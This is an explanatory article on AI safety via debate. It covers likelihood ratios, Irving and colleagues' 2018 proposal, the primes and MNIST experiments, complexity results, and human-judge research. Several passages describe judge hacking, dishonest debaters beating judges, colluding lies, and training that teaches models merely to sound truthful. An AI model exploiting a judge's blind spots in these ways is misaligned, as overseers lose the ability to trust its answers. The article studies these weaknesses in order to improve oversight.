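# Whether the more persuasive argument is the true one

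## What it means for an argument's persuasiveness to be evidence of its truth

Someone who must choose between two people arguing for opposite answers often cannot check the facts, and so goes by which case is more convincing. Jurors do this, and so do patients whose doctors disagree. Since 2018, researchers in AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm, have studied a version in which AI systems argue and developers train them on the judge's verdict. In all of these settings, the verdict is evidence about the facts only to the extent that true answers tend to have more convincing arguments. Researchers disagree about how strong that tendency is and whether it persists as the arguers become more skilled.

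*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) includes the transcript of one such choice. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the science-fiction story "The Cool War", sold small arms to some Cubans. The two debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Debater A answered that Pashkov wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and Debater B that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The judge began at 50–50. A quoted a passage in which two arrested Cuban agents protested that a little Russian had framed them. B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans just before the sale, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for B, then to 60% for A after one more exchange. A then quoted the line in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' ammunition invoice in a stolen car, and the judge finished at 99% for A,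 the right answer.

In a separate session on the same question, a judge heard only from an adviser arguing for B, over many more rounds. The judge asked what the other side would cite and suspected that the adviser might be hiding something, but still voted 60–40 for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts by hand to illustrate a point, so they help explain how a judge reaches a verdict but can't establish how often verdicts are right.

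B's best quotation was genuine, so the case helps distinguish validity, persuasiveness and truth, which people confuse. An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. B's argument was not valid, since a spy may tell his customers whatever closes the sale. Strictly, A's was not valid either, because a man can frame buyers whom he first armed for some other reason. Persuasiveness is how far an argument moves a given judge toward its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true, so it depends on both the argument and the judge. This judge leaned toward B partly because of missing that A's first quotation mentioned arms, and later apologised for the oversight. A more attentive reader might never have leaned that way. Truth is a property of the conclusion alone, so it did not depend on what either debater wrote.

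The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, described two routes by which a novice can judge between rival experts. On the direct route, the novice comes to see that the premises are true and that they support the conclusion. Novices often can't do this, because most of the premises lie inside the expertise they lack. On the indirect route, the novice compares how the experts argue. If one expert answers every point while the other leaves rebuttals standing, the novice may infer that the first knows more and is therefore probably right. Goldman calls this kind of superiority an indicator, though not a conclusive one. Quick, smooth replies are an even weaker indicator, because coached witnesses and skilled debaters give them too. The judge of "The Cool War" used a bit of both routes, noting at the end that A's passages came later in the story than B's and that B had not contested them.

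### The likelihood ratio

Probability theory gives "indicator" an exact meaning. Take the chance that a side seems stronger if it is right, and divide it by the chance that the same side seems stronger if it is wrong:

likelihood ratio = P(seems stronger, given that it is right) / P(seems stronger, given that it is wrong)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* states the law of likelihood, a general rule that evidence supports one hypothesis over an incompatible rival exactly when the evidence is more probable under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. If the ratio is 1, the judge's impression that one side's argument is stronger is not evidence for either side, and if it is below 1, the impression is evidence against that side.

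Suppose exactly one of two answers is right, and the judge picks the right one with probability *a*, whichever it is. An answer's case then seems stronger with probability *a* if the answer is right, and with probability 1 − *a* if it is wrong, since the judge picks a wrong answer only by failing to pick the right one. The ratio of the first probability to the second is *a*/(1 − *a*).

Multiplying the odds an answer had beforehand by the ratio gives its updated odds. For example, an answer might start with a probability of 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the judge might then find its case the stronger.

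- If *a* is 60%, the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds become 0.375, and the probability rises to about 27%.
- If *a* is 90%, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds become 2.25, and the probability rises to about 69%.

So a judge who is right 60% of the time, which is better than chance, can endorse an answer that is still much more likely wrong than right. If the answer starts with a 20% chance of being right, the verdict makes it more likely right than wrong only if *a* is above 80%.

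Suppose a judge checks single answers and approves all of them, in a batch where 80% are correct. The judge's accuracy is 80%, but it was certain to approve each answer whether right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and its approval is not evidence that an answer is correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that judges who hear only an answer's defender tend to agree with the defender. For this reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* scores judges with a measure that gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers, instead of plain accuracy.

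The starting 20% must also come from somewhere other than the verdict. If the judge relied on the same background knowledge that produced the 20%, combining the 20% with the verdict counts that knowledge twice. Adding judges raises a similar problem. Two judges who err independently, each right 60% of the time, give a combined ratio of 2.25 when they agree, which raises 20% to 36%. But Goldman shows that a second opinion adds nothing if the second judge is as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. Two judges who always make the same mistakes provide no more evidence than one, so the answer stays at 27%.

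### What the accuracy depends on

*a* depends at least as much on the question as on the judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) give the limiting case of a coin flip that both debaters have seen and the judge has not. The judge has nothing to check, so argument can't usefully settle the matter, and *a* should be 50%. When there is something to check, Irving and Askell expect argument to amplify the judge's existing tendencies. The honest debater can help a judge who is willing to drop a bias once someone points it out, but a judge who welcomes statements that flatter the bias may end up further from the truth.

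The arguers matter too. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate reading-comprehension questions. They measured a debater's persuasiveness by its win rate, the share of contests in which the judge picked its answer. Each debater argued both sides of every question, so that getting the easier side could not inflate its win rate. A win rate can be computed without knowing the right answers. Khan and colleagues then converted win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the difference between two ratings determines the expected result. Where they knew the answers, they gave each debater one rating for arguing the correct side and another for arguing the incorrect side.

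When a debater meets a copy of itself, their formula implies

*a*/(1 − *a*) = 10^(gap/400)

where the gap is the correct-side rating minus the incorrect-side rating. The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio from the worked example. A gap of about 70 points corresponds to the ratio of 1.5, and a gap of about 382 points to the ratio of 9. The gap is one way to express what the rest of the discussion calls the truth advantage, the amount by which arguments for true answers persuade better than equally skilled arguments for false ones.

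Overall skill does not appear in the formula. If a debater gains 200 points on both sides, it becomes far more persuasive, but the judge's verdict is no more or less informative. If practice improves the debater's arguments on both sides but helps the false side more, the verdict becomes less informative. Khan and colleagues found that the true side's advantage grew with skill in their debates, while judges who heard a single adviser became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive. Accuracy measured with one set of arguers therefore may not hold for more skilled ones.

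### From verdicts to training

In AI research, debate is a method in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides which is right. The judge is a person or a model, usually one that knows less than the debaters. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a form of scalable oversight, which lets people or weaker models supervise AI systems on tasks the supervisors could not judge unaided. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael asks, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?"

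Debate training would supplement or replace the established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training then adjusts the first model, by trial and error, toward outputs that the second model scores highly. Debate training follows the same process but replaces the score with a judge's verdict. In both methods, truth affects training only through the people or models doing the judging. Michael and colleagues point out that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings teaches a model merely to sound truthful, even if nobody intends this. Irving and Askell note that a system trained on human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people say are best.

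When a judge's verdicts train a model, some mistakes do more harm than others. Elasky and colleagues observe that rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward, whereas endorsing a wrong one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. The pattern of the mistakes matters as well as their number. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time and its errors are random and unrelated to anything the model can control. True answers then earn the reward more often than false ones, so training should still drift toward truth, if slowly. Now suppose the errors all come from one weakness, such as trusting any claim that comes with a quotation. A model that happens to exploit this weakness gets the reward each time, so training makes the habit more common. The judge's accuracy then falls below 60%, because that figure was an average over arguments nobody had yet tuned to the weakness. Carro,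 Mester and colleagues (2026) call this kind of exploitation judge hacking in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

This matters more the more training relies on such judgements. According to Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, human judgements enter at every stage, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system, and biased judgement and the limits of the supervisor's expertise are among the main bottlenecks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a stronger claim about research tasks that people cannot easily supervise. It argues that human approval of this work does not indicate correctness, and that training directly on that approval is not sufficient. In the terms used above, the worry is that the ratio is close to 1 on the tasks where supervisors most need it to be high.

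### What experiments compare debate with

If a judge would be right 85% of the time unaided and is also right 85% of the time after a debate, the verdict has a ratio of about 5.7 (85% right to 15% wrong), but none of that comes from the arguments. Experimenters therefore need a baseline, and they have used several that measure different things.

One baseline is the same judge's accuracy before the debate. This comparison measures change directly, but the result depends on who the judges are. Carro and colleagues arranged their human study so that about half of the participants held a false belief about the general topic, and those assigned to debate began at 41.3% accuracy. Since there were two options, guessing at random would have raised their accuracy to 50%, a gain of nearly nine points. They reached 57.6%, so about half of the rise only brought them up to chance.

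Another baseline is the accuracy of a judge who answers with no help. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, treat this as a level that any oversight method ought to exceed. That level depends on what the judge can see. In the reading-comprehension experiments, the judge cannot read the story, so an unaided judge is close to guessing, and a debate can help just by supplying quotations. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit came from access to evidence rather than better weighing of arguments.

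Debate is most often compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer, which may be false. The experimenter usually assigns the adviser the false answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of learning from human feedback, in which an expert may mislead a supervisor who has nobody else to ask. It is a reasonable model of that case, but debate can easily beat it. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about their own results, in which debate beat consultancy on every task but often gave a judge weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone.

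In a single experiment, debate can beat one baseline and lose to another. When Carro and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, without giving it any prior belief, its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% over the debates and from 84.4% to 76.6% over the consultancies, in which it received one-sided advice. Debate finished about two points ahead of consultancy and six points below the judge's starting accuracy, although neither difference was statistically significant. A lead over consultancy can also overstate how much debate helped. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 were 70.1% accurate after debate and 60.0% accurate after consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points, and consultancy lowered it by 1.4. The remaining 1.8 points of the gap came from the debate judges starting out more accurate.

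Some researchers have built stricter versions of one-sided advice, or consultancy. Elasky and colleagues let the adviser defend an answer it produced itself, so it is no longer forced to argue for answers it was assigned and that are false. They also add a condition in which the judge sees the proposed answer with no further speeches for it. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) show the judge two one-sided cases, written by advisers who never respond to each other. If judges are still more accurate after a debate, the extra accuracy comes from rebuttal, since they hear both sides in both setups.

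## The view that truth has the advantage in a debate

People who expect debate to work generally believe that truth has an advantage because a true claim is easier to defend than a false one.

### Earlier versions of the claim

Aristotle made this claim in *Rhetoric*, where he wrote that true and just things "have a natural tendency to prevail over their opposites". He concluded that if judges decide wrongly, the speakers with the better case have only themselves to blame. He advised speakers to learn to argue both sides of a question, so that they could see the facts clearly and answer an unfair opponent, but he thought the true side was nearly always easier to prove and to believe. He had less confidence in judges, who in lawsuits are deciding other people's affairs and, he thought, tend to surrender to the speakers. He compared rousing a judge's anger or pity to warping a carpenter's rule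 before using it.

In *Areopagitica*, a 1644 pamphlet against the licensing of books, Milton asked who "ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter". He admitted that truth at first looks less plausible than many errors to people influenced by prejudice and custom, but he thought it could still win the argument.

Mill (1859) argued in *On Liberty* that most opinions are reasonable because people can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, and "wrong opinions and practices gradually yield to fact and argument". He thought the power of the human mind couldn't be the reason, since ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging any matter that is not self-evident.

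In *On Liberty*, though, Mill called it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution. By his count the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities crushed it each time. He wrote that people are no more zealous for truth than for error, and that the real advantage of a true opinion is that people will generally keep rediscovering it until it reappears at a time when it can survive. That advantage works over centuries, so it is little help to a judge who must decide after one exchange. Mill also thought that free discussion often hardens the partisans who take part in it, and that the benefit goes to the "calmer and more disinterested bystander", which is the role a judge in an AI debate is supposed to fill. He thought that rival opinions usually each contain part of the truth, and a contest with one winner is a poor way to settle such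 questions.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, based debate training on this idea. In its simplest version, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, play a game:

1. Both receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
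5. One side's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each system to raise its own chance of winning.

A game with the property in step 5 is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both systems when both are honest, but nobody can define honesty in advance precisely enough to reward it, so under that scheme the two could collude on lies that fit together. In their proposal, nobody tells either system to lie, whereas in most experiments on debate the experimenter assigns one side the false answer. Once training is over, developers can stop after step 2 and use the answer.

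The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The claim also favors an honest debater who is under attack. If Alice's answer is right, Bob can beat it only with a false or misleading objection, which should be easier for Alice to refute than for Bob to make. When the claim holds, a liar loses more often than not to an equally skilled honest opponent, so a system that learns to win should learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues hoped that at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They did not claim to have proved this. They considered whether lying is harder than refuting a lie to be an empirical question, and thought the answer might vary by setting.

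Supporters of the proposal also have to explain how a short exchange could settle a hard question. The full case for an answer is a tree in which every point branches into possible replies, and every reply into further replies. With ten possible statements at each of six turns, there are a million possible debates, and the judge reads only one of them.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither mentions Bali's beaches or the pleasant Alaskan summer, because those wouldn't change the outcome. If Alice now switched to Hawaii, she would lose, since she would be admitting that Bali beats Alaska. The debate ends when one side has no further reply that would change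 the judge's mind and resigns. It should not end just because the judge feels sure, since a judge could have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

One path can stand for the whole tree only because each side picks the best reply it can find. If Alice loses, probably none of her other branches was any better. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, in which a beginner cannot tell whether a professional's move was good but can count the score at the end. The winner of a single game between two professionals is probably the stronger player. A game between two people who barely know the rules would reveal much less about which opening move was best, and the same is true of a debate between weak debaters.

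This method asks judges to behave in a way they may find odd. In competitive debating, a speaker is penalized for leaving an opponent's point unanswered, but here a debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who has heard one moving argument and one misleading one might still believe the moving one after the misleading one is refuted. The method also has difficulty with cases that rest on many weak clues, since refuting one clue proves little. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the debater has overstated it.

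### Narrowing a false claim to one fact

Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers to show how a debate can isolate a lie. In a small version of their example, Alice claims there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. The judge has no time to count them, but can add and can check whether a single number is prime.

Alice divides her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. Her two figures must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong. Bob disputes a wrong one, Alice divides that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left.

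| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 |

Alice has ended up claiming that 51 is prime. The judge finds that 51 is 3 × 17 and rules for Bob.

Alice could choose where to hide the extra prime but couldn't get rid of it, because every division had to preserve her total. If she had said 18 at the start, her count would have been right for every range Bob disputed, and he would have lost when the judge checked the last number. The judge checked one number out of 64. Doubling the range adds only one more division, so a dispute about a billion numbers would take about thirty. Bob did much more work than the judge, since he had to know which half was wrong at each stage. Later researchers found arguments in which neither debater can feasibly locate the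 error, and the procedure fails for these.

### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about which problems such a procedure can solve, using ideas from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, *n*. If that power is 3 and *n* is 100, the method takes about a million steps. Trying every combination of 100 yes-or-no choices takes 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. Computer scientists usually treat polynomial time as the standard for what is practical, and Irving and colleagues use it to represent the limits of a human judge.

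A polynomial-time judge working alone can settle the problems in the class P. If one powerful system proposes an answer with supporting evidence and the judge only has to check it, the judge can settle problems in NP, the class in which a correct "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to verify. For example, finding the solution to a large sudoku may take a very long search, but checking a completed grid is easy.

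Some questions have no such evidence. Suppose someone asks whether the first player can force a win from a given Go position, with a limit on the number of turns. Showing the judge a good first move proves nothing, because the opponent might have an answer to it, and a list covering every possible reply would be far too long. A debate gets around this by having the two sides play the game out. In symbols, Alice wins a debate of two statements if

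there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

where *q* is the question, *x* is Alice's statement, *y* is Bob's reply, and *H* is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning that the judge sides with Alice. Each further turn adds another "there is" for Alice or "for every" for Bob. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, formulas of this kind cover exactly the class PSPACE. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer has to run. PSPACE includes all of NP and, most theorists believe, a great deal more.

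The proof relies on a standard theorem that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as an alternating formula of this type with a polynomial-time *H*. The formula is true exactly when Alice can win whatever Bob does. So if *H* is the judge and both sides play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the answer to the problem is yes.

In the theorem, the mathematician can choose a judge to suit the problem, but nobody can choose a human mind this way. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They take from it that a weak judge need not severely limit what debate can establish, and they infer that above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' capacity is practically the only limit. They leave open whether people are above that threshold.

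Several things must be true before the theorem says much about trained systems and human judges:

- Both debaters play perfectly. The theorem gives them unlimited computing power, whereas real systems only approximate good play. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters near the optimum would still be trying to be honest, but admit that this is "far from a solid argument".
- The judge is right about the last step. The judge in the theorem has limited time but makes no errors. A biased judge could get even a simple final step wrong, which is the starting point for the view that a skilled debater can win from either side.
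- The evidence is genuine. Debaters may reveal part of a document or image too large for the judge to take in, but they must not be able to forge it.
- The two sides are about equally strong. Otherwise the stronger one may tell lies that the other cannot refute. Developers can arrange this by using the same model for both roles.
- Training reaches honest play and stays there. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both systems learn honesty, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then lose for a while to a system that has gone back to lying.

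Later theoretical work revisited some of these assumptions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models debates as games to study which of them promote true answers. It contrasts solving a system of equations with choosing a restaurant or an immigration policy, where misleading arguments may allow a compelling lie to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops the assumption of unlimited computing power. Its debaters run in polynomial time, and the computation they argue about depends on human judgements. Under suitable assumptions, a judge can verify any polynomial-time computation of this kind by consulting human judgement a constant number of times, however long the computation is. The debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that people could check in full, given enough time. This result covers fewer problems than PSPACE, but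 its debaters are closer to ones that someone could build.

### The image experiment

In 2018 language models could not hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six of its bright pixels, picked at random. It was right 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six.

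Two players saw the whole image, one assigned to be honest and the other to lie. In the main version, each player first named a digit, and the two then took turns revealing one bright pixel at a time. They could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them. The player whose digit got the higher score from the judge won. For each image, the liar tried all nine wrong digits and won if any of them succeeded. In a second version, the liar did not have to name a digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong.

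| How the judge got its pixels | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| From a debate, liar not committed to a digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| From a debate, liar committed to a digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The percentages are the judge's accuracy, which in a debate equals the honest player's win rate. Irving and colleagues highlight the rise from 59.4% to 88.9%, but part of that rise comes from changing the task, because the judge chooses among ten digits when working alone and between two when the liar has committed to one. The first two rows are easier to compare because the judge chooses among all ten digits in both. There, debate added 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six, which is still a real gain given that a liar picked half of the evidence.

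The difference between the two debate rows fits the theory well. A liar who can change the story as the pixels appear does much better than one who has to stick to it. With four pixels and no commitment, an honest player who moved first won only 51.0% of the time. Having to stick to a definite claim made lying difficult, as it did for Alice and her 19 primes.

The judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because the rules let players reveal only bright pixels. An honest player could have ruled out an 8 by revealing a dark spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules didn't allow it. So a false claim can win even when every piece of evidence is genuine, if the rules exclude the evidence that would settle the matter.

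We can learn little about human judges from the experiment. This judge had no opinions about the images and no loyalty to a side, and it never had to follow an argument in words. The players did not learn to debate either; a search program chose their moves by trying thousands of continuations on the judge itself, which nobody could do with a person. The result is evidence that an honest player can beat a dishonest one when both show true evidence, at least when the judge is one simple classifier.

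Irving and colleagues tried a similar game informally with people. Two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was before a judge who could not see it, and each player could reveal one pixel. In their example, Alice truthfully says that a spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle around it. Bob has to lie again to explain why there isn't, and this continues until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal. Irving and colleagues report that the honest player usually won once people knew how to play, but they published no figures, and formal experiments with human judges came later.

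### People as judges of other people's arguments

A human judge in a debate only has to evaluate arguments, not produce them. Some psychologists think people are better at evaluating arguments than at producing them. If they are right, the view that truth has the advantage would have a basis in how human judges think.

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, proposed the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could exchange arguments, and only secondarily to improve private thinking. Communication lasts only if both speakers and listeners benefit. Listeners who believed everything would be easy to deceive, but those who believed only people they already trusted would miss a lot of useful information. Arguments address this problem because a listener can examine them without trusting the speaker. Because speakers gain by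 finding support for their own side and listeners gain by telling good support from bad, Mercier (2016), in *The Argumentative Theory*, predicts that people will be biased and lazy when they produce arguments but demanding and objective when they evaluate someone else's.

The best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". About 10% of people solve it alone. In experiments that Mercier and Sperber cite, groups that discussed it reached about 80%. On problems of this type, one member who understands the solution can usually convince the rest. Transcripts suggest that most of the others give up their first answer only once thoroughly convinced it was wrong, rather than deferring to whoever seems cleverest. But these problems have a demonstrably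 correct answer, and Mercier and Sperber describe the results for group tasks in general as very mixed.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested more directly how producing arguments differs from evaluating them. They gave 237 people five logic problems and asked them to justify their answers. The participants then saw each problem again with an answer and argument supposedly from somebody else. For one problem, the experimenters presented participants' own answer and argument as another person's, and a different answer as their own. Among those who did not notice the switch, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for invalid answers and 41% of their arguments for valid ones. In a second experiment, the overall rejection rate was 58%.

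These participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, but not very well. They accepted 59% of the arguments for valid answers and 34% of those for invalid answers, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. A judge who picks the right one of two answers about 63% of the time provides equally strong evidence. The figures exclude the 53% of participants who said they had noticed the switch. People whose original answer was right were more likely to notice, so those who remained were not a typical group.

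Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, objects that Mercier and Sperber did not adequately defend one of their assumptions about what is evolutionarily advantageous. But the case for debate does not depend on the evolutionary part of their theory, as long as people are good at evaluating arguments.

A more serious objection is that people may not judge arguments well when they already have an opinion. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* cites a series of studies in which people rated everyday arguments for claims they agreed with as better than arguments against those claims. Psychologists call this myside bias, and it affects the skill that debate relies on. Mercier's partial answer is that people can recognise a good argument and still reasonably reject its conclusion if they had strong grounds for believing otherwise. That would explain why they keep their opinions,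 but not why they rate the opposing arguments as worse.

Discussion helps less with this problem than the Wason results might suggest. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* describes two studies in which people judged whether conclusions about factual matters followed from their premises. Groups did only modestly better than individuals and were only slightly less likely to accept an argument because its conclusion was believable. Irving and colleagues had anticipated this tendency and suggested giving more weight to better judges, citing evidence that tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predict who is prone to it. Such tests may not predict myside bias. According to *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, people who score high on open-minded thinking are less prone to most cognitive biases but favour their own side about as much as everyone else.

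## The view that a skilled debater can win from either side

Sceptics of debate can accept that every false claim has a weak point but doubt that the judge will recognise it when a skilled enough speaker defends the claim. A commenter under *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, gives the strongest form of this view. The commenter tentatively expects better debaters to become better at convincing people of both true and false propositions. On a complex question, such as whether a certain AI program would be unsafe to run, the most capable debaters would find either answer about equally easy to defend. The verdict would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it would provide no evidence about which answer is true.

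In a weaker version of this view, judges usually favour the true side but have a few blind spots. Those blind spots would still leave training open to judge hacking.

### Public discourse and markets

The post summarises a conversation with John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. According to the post, debate depends on the assumption that as debaters' skill grows without limit, their best strategy converges on valid arguments for true conclusions.

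Public discourse looks like a counterexample, because simple and appealing falsehoods often spread further than complicated truths. The post's example is the argument that the law should guarantee a fair minimum wage because many people work hard and can barely live on their pay. The post considers this argument mistaken, but a compelling rebuttal might take a short textbook on supply and demand. The post also allows that more sophisticated arguments for a minimum wage may succeed.

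The example is awkward because economists still disagree about what minimum wages do, and the supply-and-demand argument may be too simple. Public discourse also differs from debate because an idea can spread among people who never hear the reply, whereas a debate judge always hears it from an opponent who gains by making it well. The post concedes that debate might do better for a related reason, since each side keeps focusing on the point most likely to persuade the judge.

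The comparison with markets is harder to answer because it applies even if competition works. In an efficient market, a seller who charges more than it costs to make one more unit loses customers to a cheaper rival, so prices fall to that cost. Similarly, a debater who uses a second-best argument gives the opponent an opening, so both should end up using their best. But markets supply what customers want to buy, even when customers are wrong about what they will enjoy. In the post's example, people expect three times as much enjoyment from a lollipop as they will get.

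Competition between debaters yields the arguments that most persuade the judge. If the judge is biased, according to the post, "any diff between what's true and what's persuasive will be exploited." Competition between sellers works the same way. Suppose a lollipop costs 15 cents, and a customer's first four are worth 40, 20, 10 and 4 cents to her. If she knew this, she would buy two. If she overestimates each one threefold, she values them at 120, 60, 30 and 12 cents, so she buys three, and the third costs 5 cents more than it is worth to her. Competition keeps the price at 15 cents but doesn't correct her mistake.

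The analogy leaves out that a debater can win by telling the judge that the other side is exploiting a bias. A rival sweet-maker gains little by telling customers that lollipops are less enjoyable than they think, because customers would then buy fewer from everyone. So the market argument applies only to biases that persist after an opponent has pointed them out. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that tricks such as needless jargon moved human judges 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used them. But they kept the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to expose the trick.

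The post also sets a very strict standard, arguing that debate is robust only if a judge would never prefer a false argument to the correct reply. A verdict can be good evidence even if debate falls short of that standard, since the judge only has to be right more often than wrong. The standard makes more sense for training, where a system may meet the same blind spot in a judge thousands of times. The post concedes that cases where the false argument wins could be too rare to matter in practice, but its author doubts it. One commenter replied that every method of forming beliefs, even ideal Bayesian reasoning, rests on starting assumptions that could be wrong. That is true, but it gives no reason to think human judges' starting assumptions are good enough.

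### Long arguments against short ones

If the truth takes a textbook to explain, a dishonest opponent has a textbook's worth of material to attack. Suppose each step of a case survives attack with probability *p*, and the whole case fails if any step fails. A case with *n* steps then stands with probability

*p*^*n*

If *p* is 95%, a 3-step case stands 86% of the time and a 20-step case only 36% of the time.

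This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that one step's failure does not change the chance that another fails. Real steps rarely are. A judge who has followed the first half of a proof will probably follow the second, and a judge who distrusts the speaker may reject all of it. If all the steps succeed or fail together, both cases succeed 95% of the time. If no two steps ever fail together, the 3-step case succeeds 85% of the time and the 20-step case never does.

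A commenter under the post called the penalty on long arguments "a feature, not a bug". Each step brings some chance of error, so a long argument is less likely to be sound. This is a good reply if the 5% is the chance that a step is false, but sceptics are worried about true steps that the judge wrongly rejects. In that case, the 20-step argument loses 64% of the time even when every step is true.

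An argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one bad step, if each inference counts as a step. Let *q* be the chance that the bad step survives attack. A 3-step case with one bad step then stands with probability 0.95² × *q*, compared with 36% for the true 20-step case. So the false case, though shorter, is more likely to stand only if the judge misses the bad step more than about 40% of the time.

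Supporters of structured debate reply that the honest side does not have to defend all twenty steps, because the debate can narrow to the disputed one, as it did with the primes, and the attack on that step must also survive scrutiny. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, another LessWrong post, bases a version of debate on this last requirement. It assumes that every bad argument, including a bad objection, has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it.

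In the post's example, someone who has found $100 asks what to do with it. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. Another objects that the person might have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. The objection seems decisive until the first system answers that a friend would take the kitten. It adds that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts.

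If the opponent can dispute only one step, and each step survives a dispute 95% of the time, a 20-step case stands as often as a 3-step one. But a good opponent will look for the step that the judge is most likely to get wrong, and a long case is more likely to contain one. Suppose one true step in twenty is so hard to explain that the judge rejects it half the time, while the judge always accepts the others. A 3-step case has a 14% chance of containing at least one hard step, and a 20-step case has a 64% chance. An opponent who always finds a hard step when there is one would beat the short case 7% of the time and the long one 32% of the time. Limiting the opponent to one step therefore reduces the penalty on length without removing it.

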